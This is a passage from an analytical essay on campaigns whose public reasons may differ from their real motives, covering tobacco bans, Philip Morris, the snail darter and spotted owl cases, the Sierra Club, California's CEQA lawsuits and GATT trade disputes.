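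Supporters gave three main justifications, the first being that smoke endangers other people even in the open air. John Banzhaf, the head of the American ASH, said of outdoor smoke, "If you can smell it, it may be killing you." A New York City coalition cited a World Health Organization statement that no level of exposure is safe. But that statement doesn't show how much smoke reaches a family thirty yards along the beach. Simon Chapman and Andrew Hyland, both editors at the journal *Tobacco Control*, reviewed the research in 2010 and found that outdoor smoke is less confined and can disperse quickly. Chapman had earlier called the evidence of outdoor risk "flimsy."

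The second justification was litter. Over about two decades, volunteers on Californian beaches had picked up 5.5 million cigarette butts, which made up about 40 percent of the items they collected but little of the weight. Officials and environmental groups also warned that butts poison children and wildlife. Bayer and Bachynski found that researchers were more cautious about these dangers than campaigners were. Reports of children swallowing butts described few significant poisonings, and one group of specialists had not found well-documented cases of wildlife eating them. Laboratory tests had shown that chemicals from butts harm fish, but such tests are a poor guide to what happens in the sea.

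The third was that children who see adults smoking will come to think it normal. A 2003 review of restrictions outside schools found only two studies supporting this. In 2008 four researchers who favoured outdoor bans admitted that nobody had done the studies needed to show that bans keep young people from starting to smoke, and argued that governments should put protecting children first when uncertain.

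Bayer took the weakness of the evidence as a sign of another motive. In PBS NewsHour's *The Real Reason Behind Public Smoking Bans* (2013), he said that "we" in public health "really wanted to make it less and less possible for people to smoke," for smokers' own good. He thought officials would not say so because they feared being accused of running a nanny state. He compared this to motorcycle helmet laws, which supporters had justified by the cost of treating injured riders when they mainly wanted to protect the riders.

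His account carries an insider's authority but rests largely on inference. People may offer weak evidence because they have a hidden motive, or because they believe it. Bayer and Bachynski themselves report that people worried about litter often started these campaigns, and that health officials joined once they saw that a ban could also reduce smoking. The residents who raked butts off the sand were probably sincere, like Yandle's Baptists. Not every official hid the aim, either, since California's health department had stated in print that its main goal was to make tobacco use less socially acceptable.

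The rules themselves are ambiguous evidence of why campaigners wanted them. California's 2002 law kept smokers 25 feet from playgrounds, which is roughly what someone worried about drifting smoke would ask for. But by 2011, 113 of the 150 beach bans and 534 of the 843 park bans covered the whole site, and concern about smoke alone doesn't seem enough to explain that. A wish to make smokers quit would explain it, but concern about litter would explain it just as well, since a smoker can drop a butt anywhere.

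National health groups mostly declined to make these arguments, preferring to fight for higher cigarette taxes and tougher indoor rules. An official of the American Lung Association told Bayer and Bachynski that campaigners should not make claims the data did not support. A representative of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading US advocacy group, said that "the last thing we want to do is put our credibility on the line." As Cabral's model of reputation would suggest, a national charity that needs Congress to believe its figures on taxes next year has more to lose from a doubtful claim about beaches than a group formed to clean up one beach. Even so, the Lung Association's New York chapter testified for that city's outdoor ban, citing a right to breathe healthy air.

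Bayer wanted officials to give their real reason. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Denormalizing Smoking*, he urges them to "assert boldly" that the harm tobacco does to smokers justifies measures to help them quit. *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking in jurisdictions with robust infrastructure for tobacco control* describes how some ethicists have defended openly paternalist tobacco policy. But Bayer told PBS NewsHour that, although making smoking less normal does increase quitting, the evidence linking the outdoor bans themselves to lower smoking rates was still weak. Officials who gave their real reason would have ended the pretence, but they would not have found the policy much easier to support with evidence.

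The public health replies were mixed. Cheryl Healton ran the American Legacy Foundation, which had paid for the data that Bayer and Bachynski used. She responded that secondhand smoke kills about 49,000 Americans a year and that cigarette butts are the most common item of litter on beaches. The death toll doesn't address the objection, because it doesn't show how many of those people inhaled the smoke in a park. The litter claim does support a ban, as long as the stated reason is litter.

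Later research gave the bans more support. Pederson, Okoli and colleagues (2016), in *Smoking on the margins*, cite newer studies showing that people can be exposed to substantial smoke outdoors, and consider this evidence strong enough to have calmed much of the controversy. It fits the earlier finding that exposure can be high close to a smoker, though it does not establish a danger across a whole beach. The researchers also studied Vancouver's 2010 ban. Observers counted smokers at three parks and three beaches before the ban and eight times in the two years after it. Smoking fell at first, but enforcement was uneven, and most of the remaining smoking seemed to be in the poorest areas. The study had no comparison city, so other causes may explain part of the fall.

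### Was there a measurable loss of trust?

Bayer predicted that people who felt officials were toying with them would stop trusting public health, and that the strategy would "backfire." He offered no survey of trust showing that this had happened. The polls he and Bachynski cited measured support for bans, which was rising. In 2000 and 2001, about a quarter of Americans wanted smoking banned in their local parks. Gallup found that support for banning smoking in all public places rose from 40 percent in 2008 to 59 percent in 2011.

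These figures suggest that the public arguments worked, or at least did not prevent the policy from becoming popular. They are little help in judging whether exposing the hidden motive damaged trust, because Bayer did not publicise his account of it until 2013. The bans survived the exposure, and New Jersey extended its restrictions to nearly all public beaches and parks in 2019. But this doesn't show that trust survived too, because a popular law can remain in force after people stop trusting the officials who promoted it.

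In the Vancouver study, eight interviewees and a focus group of four brought up the city's ban without prompting before it took effect, and most of them opposed it. They objected that it infringed smokers' rights, might stigmatise smokers and would be hard to enforce. Pederson and colleagues do not list feeling misled among the reasons, but these were only a dozen people and they had heard no accusation of deceit, so their views are weak evidence of how others would react to one.

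Ten years after Bayer's warning, Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023) compared the secondhand-smoke controversy with the distrust of health authorities that grew during the COVID-19 pandemic, and described a habit of turning scientific questions into moral campaigns in both. Distrust over smoking policy could have carried over into the pandemic, but lockdowns, changing advice on masks and other recent events also gave people reasons to doubt officials. Comparing the two episodes can't show how much of the distrust, if any, came from beach smoking bans. The loss of trust Bayer warned of is still a reasonable but unconfirmed prediction.

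### Proposition 188

Cigarette companies also campaigned in the language of public health. In 1994 Philip Morris led an effort to put Proposition 188 before California's voters. The committee behind it called itself Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions, and its billboards promised tough rules, so anyone who knew only that much would have taken it for a health campaign.

The measure would have created one set of smoking rules for the whole state, but weaker ones than many Californians already had. It would have overridden hundreds of local ordinances and a new state law against smoking in most indoor workplaces, and it would have stopped cities from passing stricter rules later. The stated reason was false in the way that mattered most, because a voter who wanted less smoking in restaurants and offices would have got more of it by voting yes.

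While the committee was gathering signatures, people complained that its paid workers had described the petition as an anti-smoking measure. State law required the committee to report its donors, so reporters and health groups could show that tobacco companies were paying for the campaign. A health foundation funded advertisements that listed the main supporters and opponents, and Koop, by then retired, appeared on television to urge a no vote. Tobacco companies spent about $18 million, far more than the health groups did, but 71 percent of voters rejected the measure.

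Voters learned two things at once, that a cigarette company was behind the measure and that it would weaken existing law. The result can't show which of these did more damage. Laboratory experiments on front groups can separate the two, because researchers can reveal a sponsor without changing anything else about the message. In California the sponsor's name probably worked partly as a clue to the contents, since few people have time to read a ballot measure but anyone can guess why Philip Morris might have written one. (OpenAI's child safety coalition raises a similar issue about sponsors and their aims.)

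Philip Morris kept campaigning under other names after the defeat. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how it fought a Massachusetts rule that would have made it disclose cigarette ingredients. The company worked through trade associations and other businesses to create the appearance of broad local opposition, and polled the public to find out which industries would make the most effective allies. The public learned of this from the company's own documents.

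### Philip Morris and the FDA

Philip Morris ran its next campaign for regulation under its own name, and the campaign succeeded. During the 1990s the company and its competitors had fought in court to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency lacked the power to do so. But in 1999, according to PR Watch's *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?*, Philip Morris had started an internal Regulatory Strategy Project to bring about FDA regulation on its own terms. It soon became the only major cigarette company to support a law giving the agency that power.

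In public, Philip Morris presented itself as a responsible maker of a risky product. In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone (2005) searched the company's internal documents for its real reasons for seeking regulation. They found that executives saw regulation as a way to repair a bad reputation, which was hurting the company's share price, political influence and staff morale. They warned that regulation could also protect the company from lawsuits and make people think its products were becoming safer. In the company's own market research, 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005).

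Competitors saw another motive. They called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising and new products would make it hard for anyone to challenge the leading brand. Yandle would expect this charge, and the companies making it had an obvious interest of their own.

Health groups therefore had to decide whether to support a law that Philip Morris, their main opponent, also wanted. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association supported it. Critics accused the Campaign of conceding too much in negotiations. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* alleges that the bill was "fracturing the tobacco control community," as Philip Morris had intended. In a 1996 planning exercise called Project Sunrise, the company had concluded that it should weaken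 its opponents' credibility and divide them.

At least one ally did leave. The bill banned most flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, which most Black smokers preferred, and in 2008 the National African American Tobacco Prevention Network withdrew its support over the exemption. The group objected to a term that anyone could read in the bill, so its objection didn't depend on uncovering a secret motive.

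Otherwise, the harm the partnership did to the Campaign is hard to measure. The biggest health charities stayed, and some of the Campaign's critics had distrusted it since 1997, when its leader, Matthew Myers, took part in settlement talks with the industry, so their hostility to the FDA bill can't all have come from the bill itself. Unlike a front group, the Campaign could also say in its defence that everyone knew which company was on its side and could ask why.

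Congress passed the law by large majorities and President Obama signed it in June 2009, even though McDaniel and Malone had published their evidence of Philip Morris's motives four years earlier. Legislators already assumed that the company was acting in its own interest, so learning the details gave them little reason to change their minds about a bill they could read for themselves.

The critics' objections to the Act's contents have held up fairly well. *Compromise or Capitulation* (2009) warned that the Act limited what states could do about the product itself, and that requirements to consider matters such as technical feasibility and smuggling would invite years of lawsuits. Companies did sue over the graphic warnings the Act required, and fifteen years later those warnings were still not on packs. But the Act also gave the FDA new powers over cigarettes, which the health groups had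 said was its purpose.

### Why some campaigns survived exposure

The clearest difference between indoor smoking bans and Proposition 188 is that the stated reason for the bans was true. Smoke did harm bystanders, so an opponent who showed that health campaigners also wanted smokers to quit still had to explain why waiters should breathe carcinogens. Proposition 188's backers promised tougher rules that the measure would not deliver, and they had no comparable reason to offer instead. Voters who had liked the promise had grounds to vote against the measure once they understood what it would do.

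Outdoor bans fall between these two cases. Cigarette butts litter beaches, and smoke reaches people sitting next to a smoker, so supporters could defend many of the rules without claiming that smoke endangers people across the whole beach. The FDA law suggests that even a self-interested sponsor need not ruin a policy if people know who the sponsor is and others want the policy for sound reasons.

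The truth of the campaigns' arguments can't be the whole explanation, because the campaigns differed in other ways too. Voters trusted cancer charities far more than cigarette companies, and might have forgiven a charity for a misleading ballot measure. With only four cases, all from tobacco, we can't separate the effect of a true argument from the effect of a trusted campaigner.

The indoor campaign also succeeded partly by luck. Campaigners who said in 1975 that secondhand smoke was killing people had guessed correctly. If Hirayama had found no effect, they would have faced the same charge as Philip Morris, of selling a policy with a false claim, and they had much more trust to lose. The British campaigners who argued that nobody should have to breathe someone else's smoke were not taking that risk, because their reason was true whatever later studies found.

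## Case histories from environmental campaigns

Environmental campaigners in the United States often have less choice than the tobacco campaigners about which reason to lead with, because the law stops a project only on certain grounds. In the 1970s, a federal court could halt a dam that would wipe out an endangered species, but not because people loved the valley behind it. People who oppose a project for one reason therefore go to court with another, and often everyone involved knows it. This makes their cases harder to classify than Proposition 188. It also puts the law itself at risk, since legislators who dislike how people use it can weaken it for everybody.

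### The snail darter and the Tellico Dam

Hank Hill, a law student in Tennessee in the early 1970s, loved the Little Tennessee River and wanted to stop the Tellico Dam, which would turn part of it into a lake. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, was building the dam. According to Montana Public Radio, Hill learned over beer with a friend that the friend's professor, the biologist David Etnier, had discovered a fish in the river. It was the snail darter, a two-inch relative of the perch.

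The US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the snail darter as endangered in 1975. According to the Department of the Interior, nobody then knew of the fish anywhere outside the stretch of the Little Tennessee River that the Tellico Dam would flood. Hiram Hill sued the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), and in *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that the Endangered Species Act barred TVA from finishing the nearly complete dam. Congress then set up a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions from the Act, but the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. In 1979 Congress attached an exemption to a spending bill, which President Carter signed, and TVA filled the lake.

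The plaintiffs argued in court about the fish, but Hill's own reason for suing was to save the river. He had hardly hidden this, since a movement to save the river was already under way when he heard about the fish. By Mahon's test, leaving the river out of a legal argument would count as reticence rather than secrecy, because the judges had to decide only whether the dam would destroy a listed species. This looks more like selective emphasis than instrumental advocacy, though newspaper readers in other states might well have thought the whole dispute was about the fish.

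Decades later, the Yale fish biologist Thomas Near and his colleagues challenged the stated reason for opposing the dam. They reported in *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* (2025) that the snail darter is not a distinct species but a population of the stargazing darter, a species described in 1886. If they are right, the dam threatened to destroy a local population, but not a species.

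Near also suggested why the mistake had happened. He called the snail darter probably the most famous case of a "conservation species concept," in which people decide that an animal is a distinct species because doing so will help conservation. Jabberwocking's *Did the snail darter never really exist?* reports that he told the New York Times the original researchers had "squinted their eyes a bit," and that people on Twitter were soon calling the affair a hoax.

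Even if the genetic evidence settles what species the fish is, it doesn't show what Etnier believed. He classified it long before anyone could compare whole genomes, and biologists regularly merge species that their predecessors had separated in good faith. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A Phony Fish Story Reveals the Need for Endangered Species Act Reform* attributes the discovery to an opponent of the dam. Opposing the dam would give him a motive to mislead, but as with Yandle's corn growers, a motive is weak evidence of deceit.

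Zygmunt Plater, the law professor who had argued the case for the fish, took offence at Near's account and answered on Montana Public Radio that an exceptionally strict economic review had unanimously found against the dam. That is a good argument against the dam, and probably closer to what many opponents cared about, but it doesn't defend the classification. Legal Planet's *What Is a Species* (2025) defends the lawsuit more directly. The Act can also protect subspecies and distinct populations, so the snail darter might have qualified anyway and the court might have ruled the same way.

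Near had hesitated to publish, partly because he knew the finding would hurt Etnier's reputation. He decided that candour would help the cause, and he expected it to earn conservationists credibility for later policy fights. "It's a conservation win if we truth-tell the story of the Snail Darter," he told Yale Scientific (*Little Fish, Big Dam*, 2025). By his account, the pushback was brutal, similar to what Siegel faced when he corrected claims about secondhand smoke.

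The Center for Biological Diversity (2025), an environmental group, acknowledged the finding and noted that it had drawn the attention of Republican politicians eager to weaken the Act. The Pacific Legal Foundation did use the finding to argue for changing the law. But critics had been attacking the Act for decades, and there seems to be no survey showing that the news changed anyone's opinion of the Act or of conservation biologists.

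The campaign to stop the dam failed in 1979 for reasons unrelated to genetics. Biologists moved some of the fish to other streams and found more elsewhere, and in 2022 the federal government declared that the species had recovered.

### The spotted owl and the old forest

In the 1980s the timber industry dominated politics in the Pacific Northwest and was rapidly cutting the old-growth forest that remained on federal land. These forests are at least 150 to 200 years old, with huge living trees, standing dead trees and fallen logs. Campaigners decided that the best way to save them was to campaign for the northern spotted owl, which couldn't live without them. *The World's Largest Ecosystem Management Plan* (Blumm, Brown and Stewart-Fusek, 2022) describes this strategy, which an Oregon public radio series called "the spotted owl theory."

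Federal rules already required the Forest Service to choose "indicator species," whose numbers would show how its decisions affected the land, and to keep the populations of existing species viable. A campaigner who cared mostly about trees could therefore truthfully call the owl a measure of the forest's health.

In 1986 the Forest Service proposed to set aside 550 areas of owl habitat. Environmental groups objected that the owl would still lose nearly half its remaining habitat within fifty years. They had been reluctant to use the Endangered Species Act because they feared that Congress would weaken or repeal it if protecting the owl proved expensive, and Tellico had given them reason to worry. But they decided the Forest Service's plan left them no better option, and in 1987 they petitioned to list the owl under the Act.

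The Fish and Wildlife Service refused to list the northern spotted owl under the Endangered Species Act. Federal judge Thomas Zilly ruled that the refusal was arbitrary because the agency had disregarded all the expert opinion on the owl's survival, including its own expert's. The agency listed the owl as threatened in 1990.

A second set of lawsuits used other laws to challenge the logging directly. William Dwyer, a federal judge in Seattle, temporarily halted timber sales in March 1989, but that October Congress overrode him and ordered federal agencies to sell 7.7 billion board feet of timber (a board foot is one foot square and an inch thick) in the next fiscal year. Ninety-five percent of the resulting sales were in old-growth owl habitat. After that order expired, Dwyer (1991) ruled on the plaintiffs' request for a permanent injunction in *Seattle Audubon Soc. v. Evans* and barred further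 sales in owl habitat until the Forest Service had a lawful plan.

By 1991 the campaigners were stating their larger aim in court. According to a campaigner who attended the hearing and later wrote Sierra Club's *The Northwest Forest Plan, Then and Now* (2025), the lawyers argued that logging was unravelling "a vast web of life" and asked for a plan to protect the owl, its habitat and the whole ecosystem. Two years later, at President Clinton's televised summit in Portland, the activist Julie Norman argued in front of him for ending old-growth logging. The campaign selectively emphasized the owl, which was its symbol and the basis of its legal case, but anyone who wanted to know about its aims for the forest could have found out.

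The strategy largely worked. The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 covered about 24 million acres and, according to High Country News' *Option 9 Survives*, protected about 80 percent of the old growth remaining in the owl's range. Federal harvests had averaged about 4 billion board feet a year in the 1980s. The plan set a goal of 1.1 billion a year, and the agencies offered an average of 526 million for sale between 1995 and 2003.

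The plan worked less well for the spotted owl. Burns (2015), in *Looking Back*, found that the owl's numbers were still falling, partly because a competitor, the barred owl, was moving into its range. Norman nevertheless considered the plan largely successful as a way to conserve old-growth habitat. Someone who cared only about spotted owls would have been disappointed, so her verdict is fairly good evidence that she most wanted to protect the old growth. She may also have cared about the owls, which would presumably be worse off without the trees.

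#### Jobs and anger

Opponents blamed the northern spotted owl for ruining timber towns. Employment in the region's primary wood-products industries fell by about 30,000 between 1990 and 2000. Blumm and colleagues cite research attributing about 11,000 of those losses to the owl's listing and the court injunctions. Roughly 11,000 more jobs were lost after the Northwest Forest Plan took effect, but the same research attributed only 400 of those losses to reduced federal harvests. Most of the rest followed owners' decisions to close mills for other reasons, including more efficient machinery.

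Two of the three authors work for environmental groups, so a sceptical reader might want to check their findings against another source. The plan largely continued restrictions that the courts had already imposed, so the larger figure is a better starting point than 400 for judging the whole campaign. Even then, an estimate depends on how many mills would have closed anyway, which is hard to know because technology, log exports and the supply of timber were all changing at once. During the 1990s, about a third of the communities in the plan area became worse off and another third became better off.

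Rural anger was intense. In 1991 someone nailed a dead owl to a sign in Olympic National Park with a note that vaguely threatened to burn down the forest. Burns attributes the anger to fear for people's livelihoods and communities. A logger who knew what the campaigners wanted had as much reason to be furious as one who thought they only wanted to protect the owl. We therefore can't tell from the anger whether using the owl as a symbol lost the campaigners more trust than demanding an end to old-growth logging would have.

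There is a little evidence about trust itself. In a 2006 Forest Service study of attempts to involve local people in managing the forests, residents complained that timber interests and environmental groups both dominated the process, and some doubted that the agency sincerely wanted to hear from anyone else. The agency and the environmental groups also distrusted each other. But nobody seems to have measured rural people's trust in environmental groups before and after the campaign, or asked them whether they felt misled about its purpose.

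Campaigners worried more about Congress. High Country News' *Judge Hints That Clinton's Forest Plan Is Dead* describes forest advocates in late 1994 who feared that winning even stronger protection in court would help conservative Republicans attack the Endangered Species Act. Judge Dwyer upheld the plan, which disappointed both sides. The Act survived, but the next year Congress temporarily exempted many timber sales from environmental laws anyway, a provision that Vice President Al Gore later called the administration's biggest mistake. This backlash was a result of winning, and complete candour about the forest would probably not have prevented it.

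### The Sierra Club and the cost of nuclear power

The Sierra Club's critics can cite a confidential 1974 memo that looks much more like a plan for instrumental advocacy. *The Rise of Atomic* reports a speech in which Michael Shellenberger, a pro-nuclear campaigner, quoted the memo, written by the club's executive director, Michael McCloskey. McCloskey predicted that the club's warnings about nuclear dangers would "supply a rationale for increasing regulation" and so raise the industry's costs.

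The quotation needs careful handling because it comes second-hand from an opponent, with words missing between the part about regulation and the part about cost. McCloskey may have been explaining the purpose of the campaign, or noting a welcome side effect of rules he wanted for safety. "Supply a rationale" does sound like someone looking for an argument to support a conclusion he has already reached. But a person who thought reactors were dangerous and also hoped they would become too expensive could have written the same sentence.

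The club's official position that year was less secretive. In early 1974 its board voted to oppose new reactors until the world had dealt with "energy over-use and unnecessary economic growth," as well as accidents, waste and the spread of weapons. *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* (Schrepfer, 1992) quotes the resolution, which lists over-use and growth first. The text the club now publishes, *Nuclear Power* (Sierra Club, 1974, amended 2016), does not include that clause and mentions only safety, waste, weapons and regulation.

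The club had openly opposed economic growth in a board resolution, but it led with safety when it addressed voters. In 1976 it campaigned for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure that would have allowed new reactors only if the legislature approved their safety and waste plans. The club emphasized that engineers had built the Diablo Canyon plant before anyone recognized an earthquake fault about two and a half miles away. Voters rejected the measure. The club had told them the truth about the fault, but probably few of them had read its views on growth.

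Shellenberger's *Clean Energy Is on the Decline* quotes Martin Litton, a Sierra Club director who had fought the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in the 1960s, as saying that he didn't really care about accidents "because there are too many people anyway," and that "playing dirty if you have a noble end" is fine. Doris Sloan, another activist, recommends using "the most emotional issue you can find." Shellenberger chose these quotations to make a case against the movement. But in FoundSF's *Battle for Bodega Bay*, the historian Thomas Wellock also found that activists in an earlier reactor fight argued about safety in public while wanting more democratic and less centralised decisions.

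Litton's attitude did not represent the whole club. Its board had endorsed the Diablo Canyon site in 1966 to keep the plant off some sand dunes. Members upheld that decision in 1967 by 11,341 votes to 5,225, and in 1969 they voted about three to one against reversing it. The novelist Wallace Stegner said one of the issues was whether the club would keep "its pledged word." Members were also voting on the club's finances and its combative director, David Brower, so the result doesn't measure how much they valued the promise. Still, the club kept the promise until 1979, five years after it had turned against new reactors in general.

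#### Did the campaign raise the cost?

In the late 1960s Pacific Gas and Electric sought permission to build Diablo Canyon as a million-kilowatt plant costing $188.4 million. The finished plant cost $5.6 billion for 2.2 million kilowatts, about 13 times as much per kilowatt. Consumer prices roughly tripled in the meantime, so the real increase was about fourfold.

Part of that increase came from real safety problems. The company had to modify the plant after geologists found the fault. In 1981, days after a large protest, it disclosed that engineers using the wrong blueprints had installed some safety equipment backwards in both reactors. Regulators would have saved the company money by ignoring these problems, but that is not a good argument against regulation.

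Experts still disagree about how much of the nuclear industry's costs came from regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that many progressive supporters of nuclear power wrongly deny that regulation mattered. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* points to labour costs and poor productivity on building sites around 1974, and to late deliveries of large equipment. It also reports that federal regulators were then trying to shorten licensing. Schrepfer also cites weaker demand for electricity, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania turned many people against reactors.

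Even if regulation caused most of the increase, the Sierra Club was only one of the groups demanding it. Sixty environmental groups had worked together at federal safety hearings in 1972 and 1973, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The hearings revealed that officials had relied on computer models of an emergency cooling system that nobody had tested in a working plant. McCloskey's memo is evidence of what he hoped or expected, but it can't show that his campaign made reactors expensive.

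By 1983 utilities had cancelled 18 reactors and postponed 27, and were ordering no new ones. The anti-nuclear movement had got much of what it wanted, though Diablo Canyon later opened. People who want to discredit the movement have since used the memo against it. Some prominent environmentalists now support nuclear power, but climate change is an obvious reason for that. No one appears to have measured whether learning about the memo lowered trust in the club. The club readopted its opposition to new reactors in 2024.

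### The Sierra Club's gas money

The Sierra Club later concealed a donor. *How Sierra Club Took Millions From Gas Industry* (Walsh, 2012) revealed that the club had accepted more than $25 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010. Most of the money came from Aubrey McClendon, the head of Chesapeake Energy, a large gas company, and it helped pay for the club's Beyond Coal campaign.

This is close to Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. The club wanted to close coal plants because they pollute, while a gas company could expect to sell more gas once the plants closed. The club was an old organisation with its own reasons for opposing coal, not a front group. But members who heard it describe gas as a "bridge fuel" to cleaner energy didn't know that a gas executive was paying for part of its work.

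In Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, Michael Brune, who became executive director in 2010, says he learned of the donations soon after taking over, when local chapters were warning about the dangers of gas drilling. With his encouragement, the board quickly ended the donations and rewrote its policy on gifts. The club says it also turned down another $30 million that donors had promised. Giving up so much money before the public knew about the donations is good evidence that its new leaders took the conflict of interest seriously.

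However, they did not tell the members for more than a year. Corporate Crime Reporter describes pressing the club for answers for several days in early 2012, then receiving a link to TIME magazine's story just before a promised interview with Brune. It accuses the club of trying to mislead its members about the money as late as that week. Brune could say that he had disclosed the donations himself, but it must have looked to some readers as if he did so because someone else was about to reveal them.

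The reaction of local chapters gives some idea of how much trust the club lost. Activists in New York had asked the national club to oppose fracking, the drilling method that had opened up new gas fields, and had met resistance. In Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), a chapter publication, they write that they had "suspected that something was amiss." The disclosure gave them a possible explanation for the club's position, but the club might have favoured gas over coal without the money, and the timing alone doesn't show whether it would have.

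CounterPunch's *The Sierra Club Took Millions From Fracking Industry* (2012) describes how Lisa Wright, a chapter leader, gave up her membership over the club's policy on shale gas. She left in May 2011, nine months before the funding was exposed, so she was objecting to a policy she knew about rather than to the secret. To estimate the damage done by the secrecy itself, we would need to know how many members left after February 2012 because of it, and no one seems to have published that figure.

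### California's Environmental Quality Act

Under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970, public agencies must study the environmental effects of projects before approving them, and must reduce the serious ones where they can. People can sue if they think an agency has done this poorly. A lawsuit can delay a project for years even if it fails, so the threat of one is useful to anyone who wants something from the developer. Neighbours may want to keep out new residents, a company may want to keep out a competitor, and a union may want the developer to hire its members.

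All of them have to argue about the environment, because that is what the law covers. Suppose a union sues on the grounds that an apartment building will pollute the air, then drops the suit when the developer signs a labour agreement that does nothing about pollution. The settlement is better evidence of the union's motive than the complaint was. The cooling system in the county example provides the same kind of test.

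The law firm Holland & Knight tried to count such cases in its 2015 report *In the Name of the Environment*, which examined suits filed between 2010 and 2012. Individuals or local associations had brought 64 percent of the suits, and most of these plaintiffs had no earlier record of environmental advocacy. Of the projects that the firm could classify as building on either developed or undeveloped land, 80 percent were infill, in areas already built up. The firm concluded that neighbours, competitors and unions were abusing a law meant to protect the environment.

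Holland & Knight's later *CEQA Lawsuits Remain a Roadblock to Housing in California* (2023) reported that suits filed in 2020 alone sought to block about 48,000 approved homes, just under half the state's annual housing production.

These counts are weaker evidence of motive than they look. Residents who form an association to fight a nearby project will have no record of environmental advocacy, even if they sincerely worry about the project's effects. The infill figure may partly reflect where developers build. A suit that sought to block a thousand homes adds a thousand to the total even if the developer later built all of them.

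Legal Planet's *Anti-CEQA Lobbyists Turn to Empirical Analysis, But Are Their Conclusions Sound* (2015) questions the conclusions of the firm's study and notes that its main author, Jennifer Hernandez, had spent much of her recent career campaigning to change the law. But it concedes that businesses sometimes use CEQA to attack competitors. Both sides therefore agree that some suits are pretexts, but disagree about how many there are and what to do about them.

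Holland & Knight also complained that people could sue anonymously, and proposed making them disclose their identities and interests, environmental or not. This rule would have exposed a competitor hiding behind a residents' association while leaving sincere plaintiffs free to sue. In June 2025 California's legislature took the blunter approach of exempting most infill housing from CEQA. A companion bill exempted other projects, including health clinics, day-care centres and some factories.

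We can't attribute those exemptions to hidden motives alone. California had a severe housing shortage, and legislators might have wanted faster approvals even if every plaintiff had sued to protect the environment. But years of stories about plaintiffs who used environmental claims as a pretext gave supporters of the exemptions a strong argument, and made it easier for politicians who cared about the environment to vote for them.

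The people who had used the law as a pretext suffered little damage to their reputations, though no one seems to have measured whether the public trusted them less. Many had sued through little-known associations, and a company or union that got its settlement could move on. In California, a neighbour who fears what a builder will dig up on an exempt site has now lost the same grounds for a lawsuit as a competitor who had no such concern. Opponents of data centers who rely on environmental review for other reasons could likewise win a local delay and leave others with a weaker law.

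## Trade measures and how tribunals tested their stated purposes

International trade tribunals come closer to examining governments' motives than judges in suits under California's environmental law come to examining plaintiffs', since those judges rarely have to ask why a plaintiff sued. Suppose a country bans imported shrimp and says it is protecting turtles. Its own shrimpers also gain from the ban, like the bootleggers in Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. A government whose exporters lose sales can demand a ruling on whether the ban fits its stated purpose. The tribunal has to publish its reasons, which leaves a fuller record than most other disputes about hidden motives do.

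### The disguised-restriction test

The main treaty is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered since 1995. It generally forbids governments from banning imports or favouring one member's goods over another's. Article XX lists exceptions, including measures to protect public morals, protect human, animal or plant life, and conserve natural resources. Its opening clause, reproduced in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, bars governments from using any such measure to discriminate in an "arbitrary or unjustifiable" way between countries in the same circumstances, or as "a disguised restriction on international trade."

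The first American draft, in 1946, contained no such limit. The Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg objected that governments often misused health rules to protect their own producers indirectly, and Britain proposed the clause to prevent abuse. The WTO's Appellate Body recounted this history in 1998 and called the clause an expression of the principle of good faith.

Judges can't know what every legislator intended, so they examine the measure itself. In a 2014 ruling on seal products, the WTO's Appellate Body explained that a panel should consider a government's own account of its purpose but need not accept it. The panel should also look at the law's text, its legislative history, and how the measure is designed and works in practice. In effect, the judges ask whether a government that cared only about the stated purpose would have written the rule this way. A county that banned new data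 centers to protect its wells, but exempted those built by local companies, would struggle to pass that test whatever its commissioners privately believed.

A bad fit between a measure and its stated purpose does not prove a hidden motive, since it may also come from political compromise or careless drafting. The tribunal doesn't have to decide the cause, so a government with a sincere purpose can lose.

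### Dolphins and turtles

In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna swim beneath dolphins, so fishing crews chase the dolphins and close a net around both. A 1972 US law aimed to reduce the number of dolphins killed this way. It also banned imports of yellowfin tuna from foreign fleets that killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the American rate. After US courts ordered the government to enforce the ban against Mexico, Mexico complained to the GATT.

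The United States argued that the ban served solely to protect dolphins. The GATT panel's report, *United States* (1991), rejected that defence. The panel thought the exceptions did not cover animals outside the importing country's jurisdiction, and found that the United States had not shown that it had exhausted the alternatives, especially negotiation. American crews had a fixed limit of 20,500 dolphins killed or injured a year, but Mexico's limit depended on how many the Americans killed during the same period, so Mexico could not know at any given time whether it was complying. The panel concluded that a restriction this unpredictable could not be "primarily aimed at the conservation of dolphins."

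That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a legislator who cared about dolphins might also have tied the limit for foreign fleets to the American record, so that it would tighten as American crews improved. The moving limit is better evidence that the rule was unfair than that anyone lied about its purpose.

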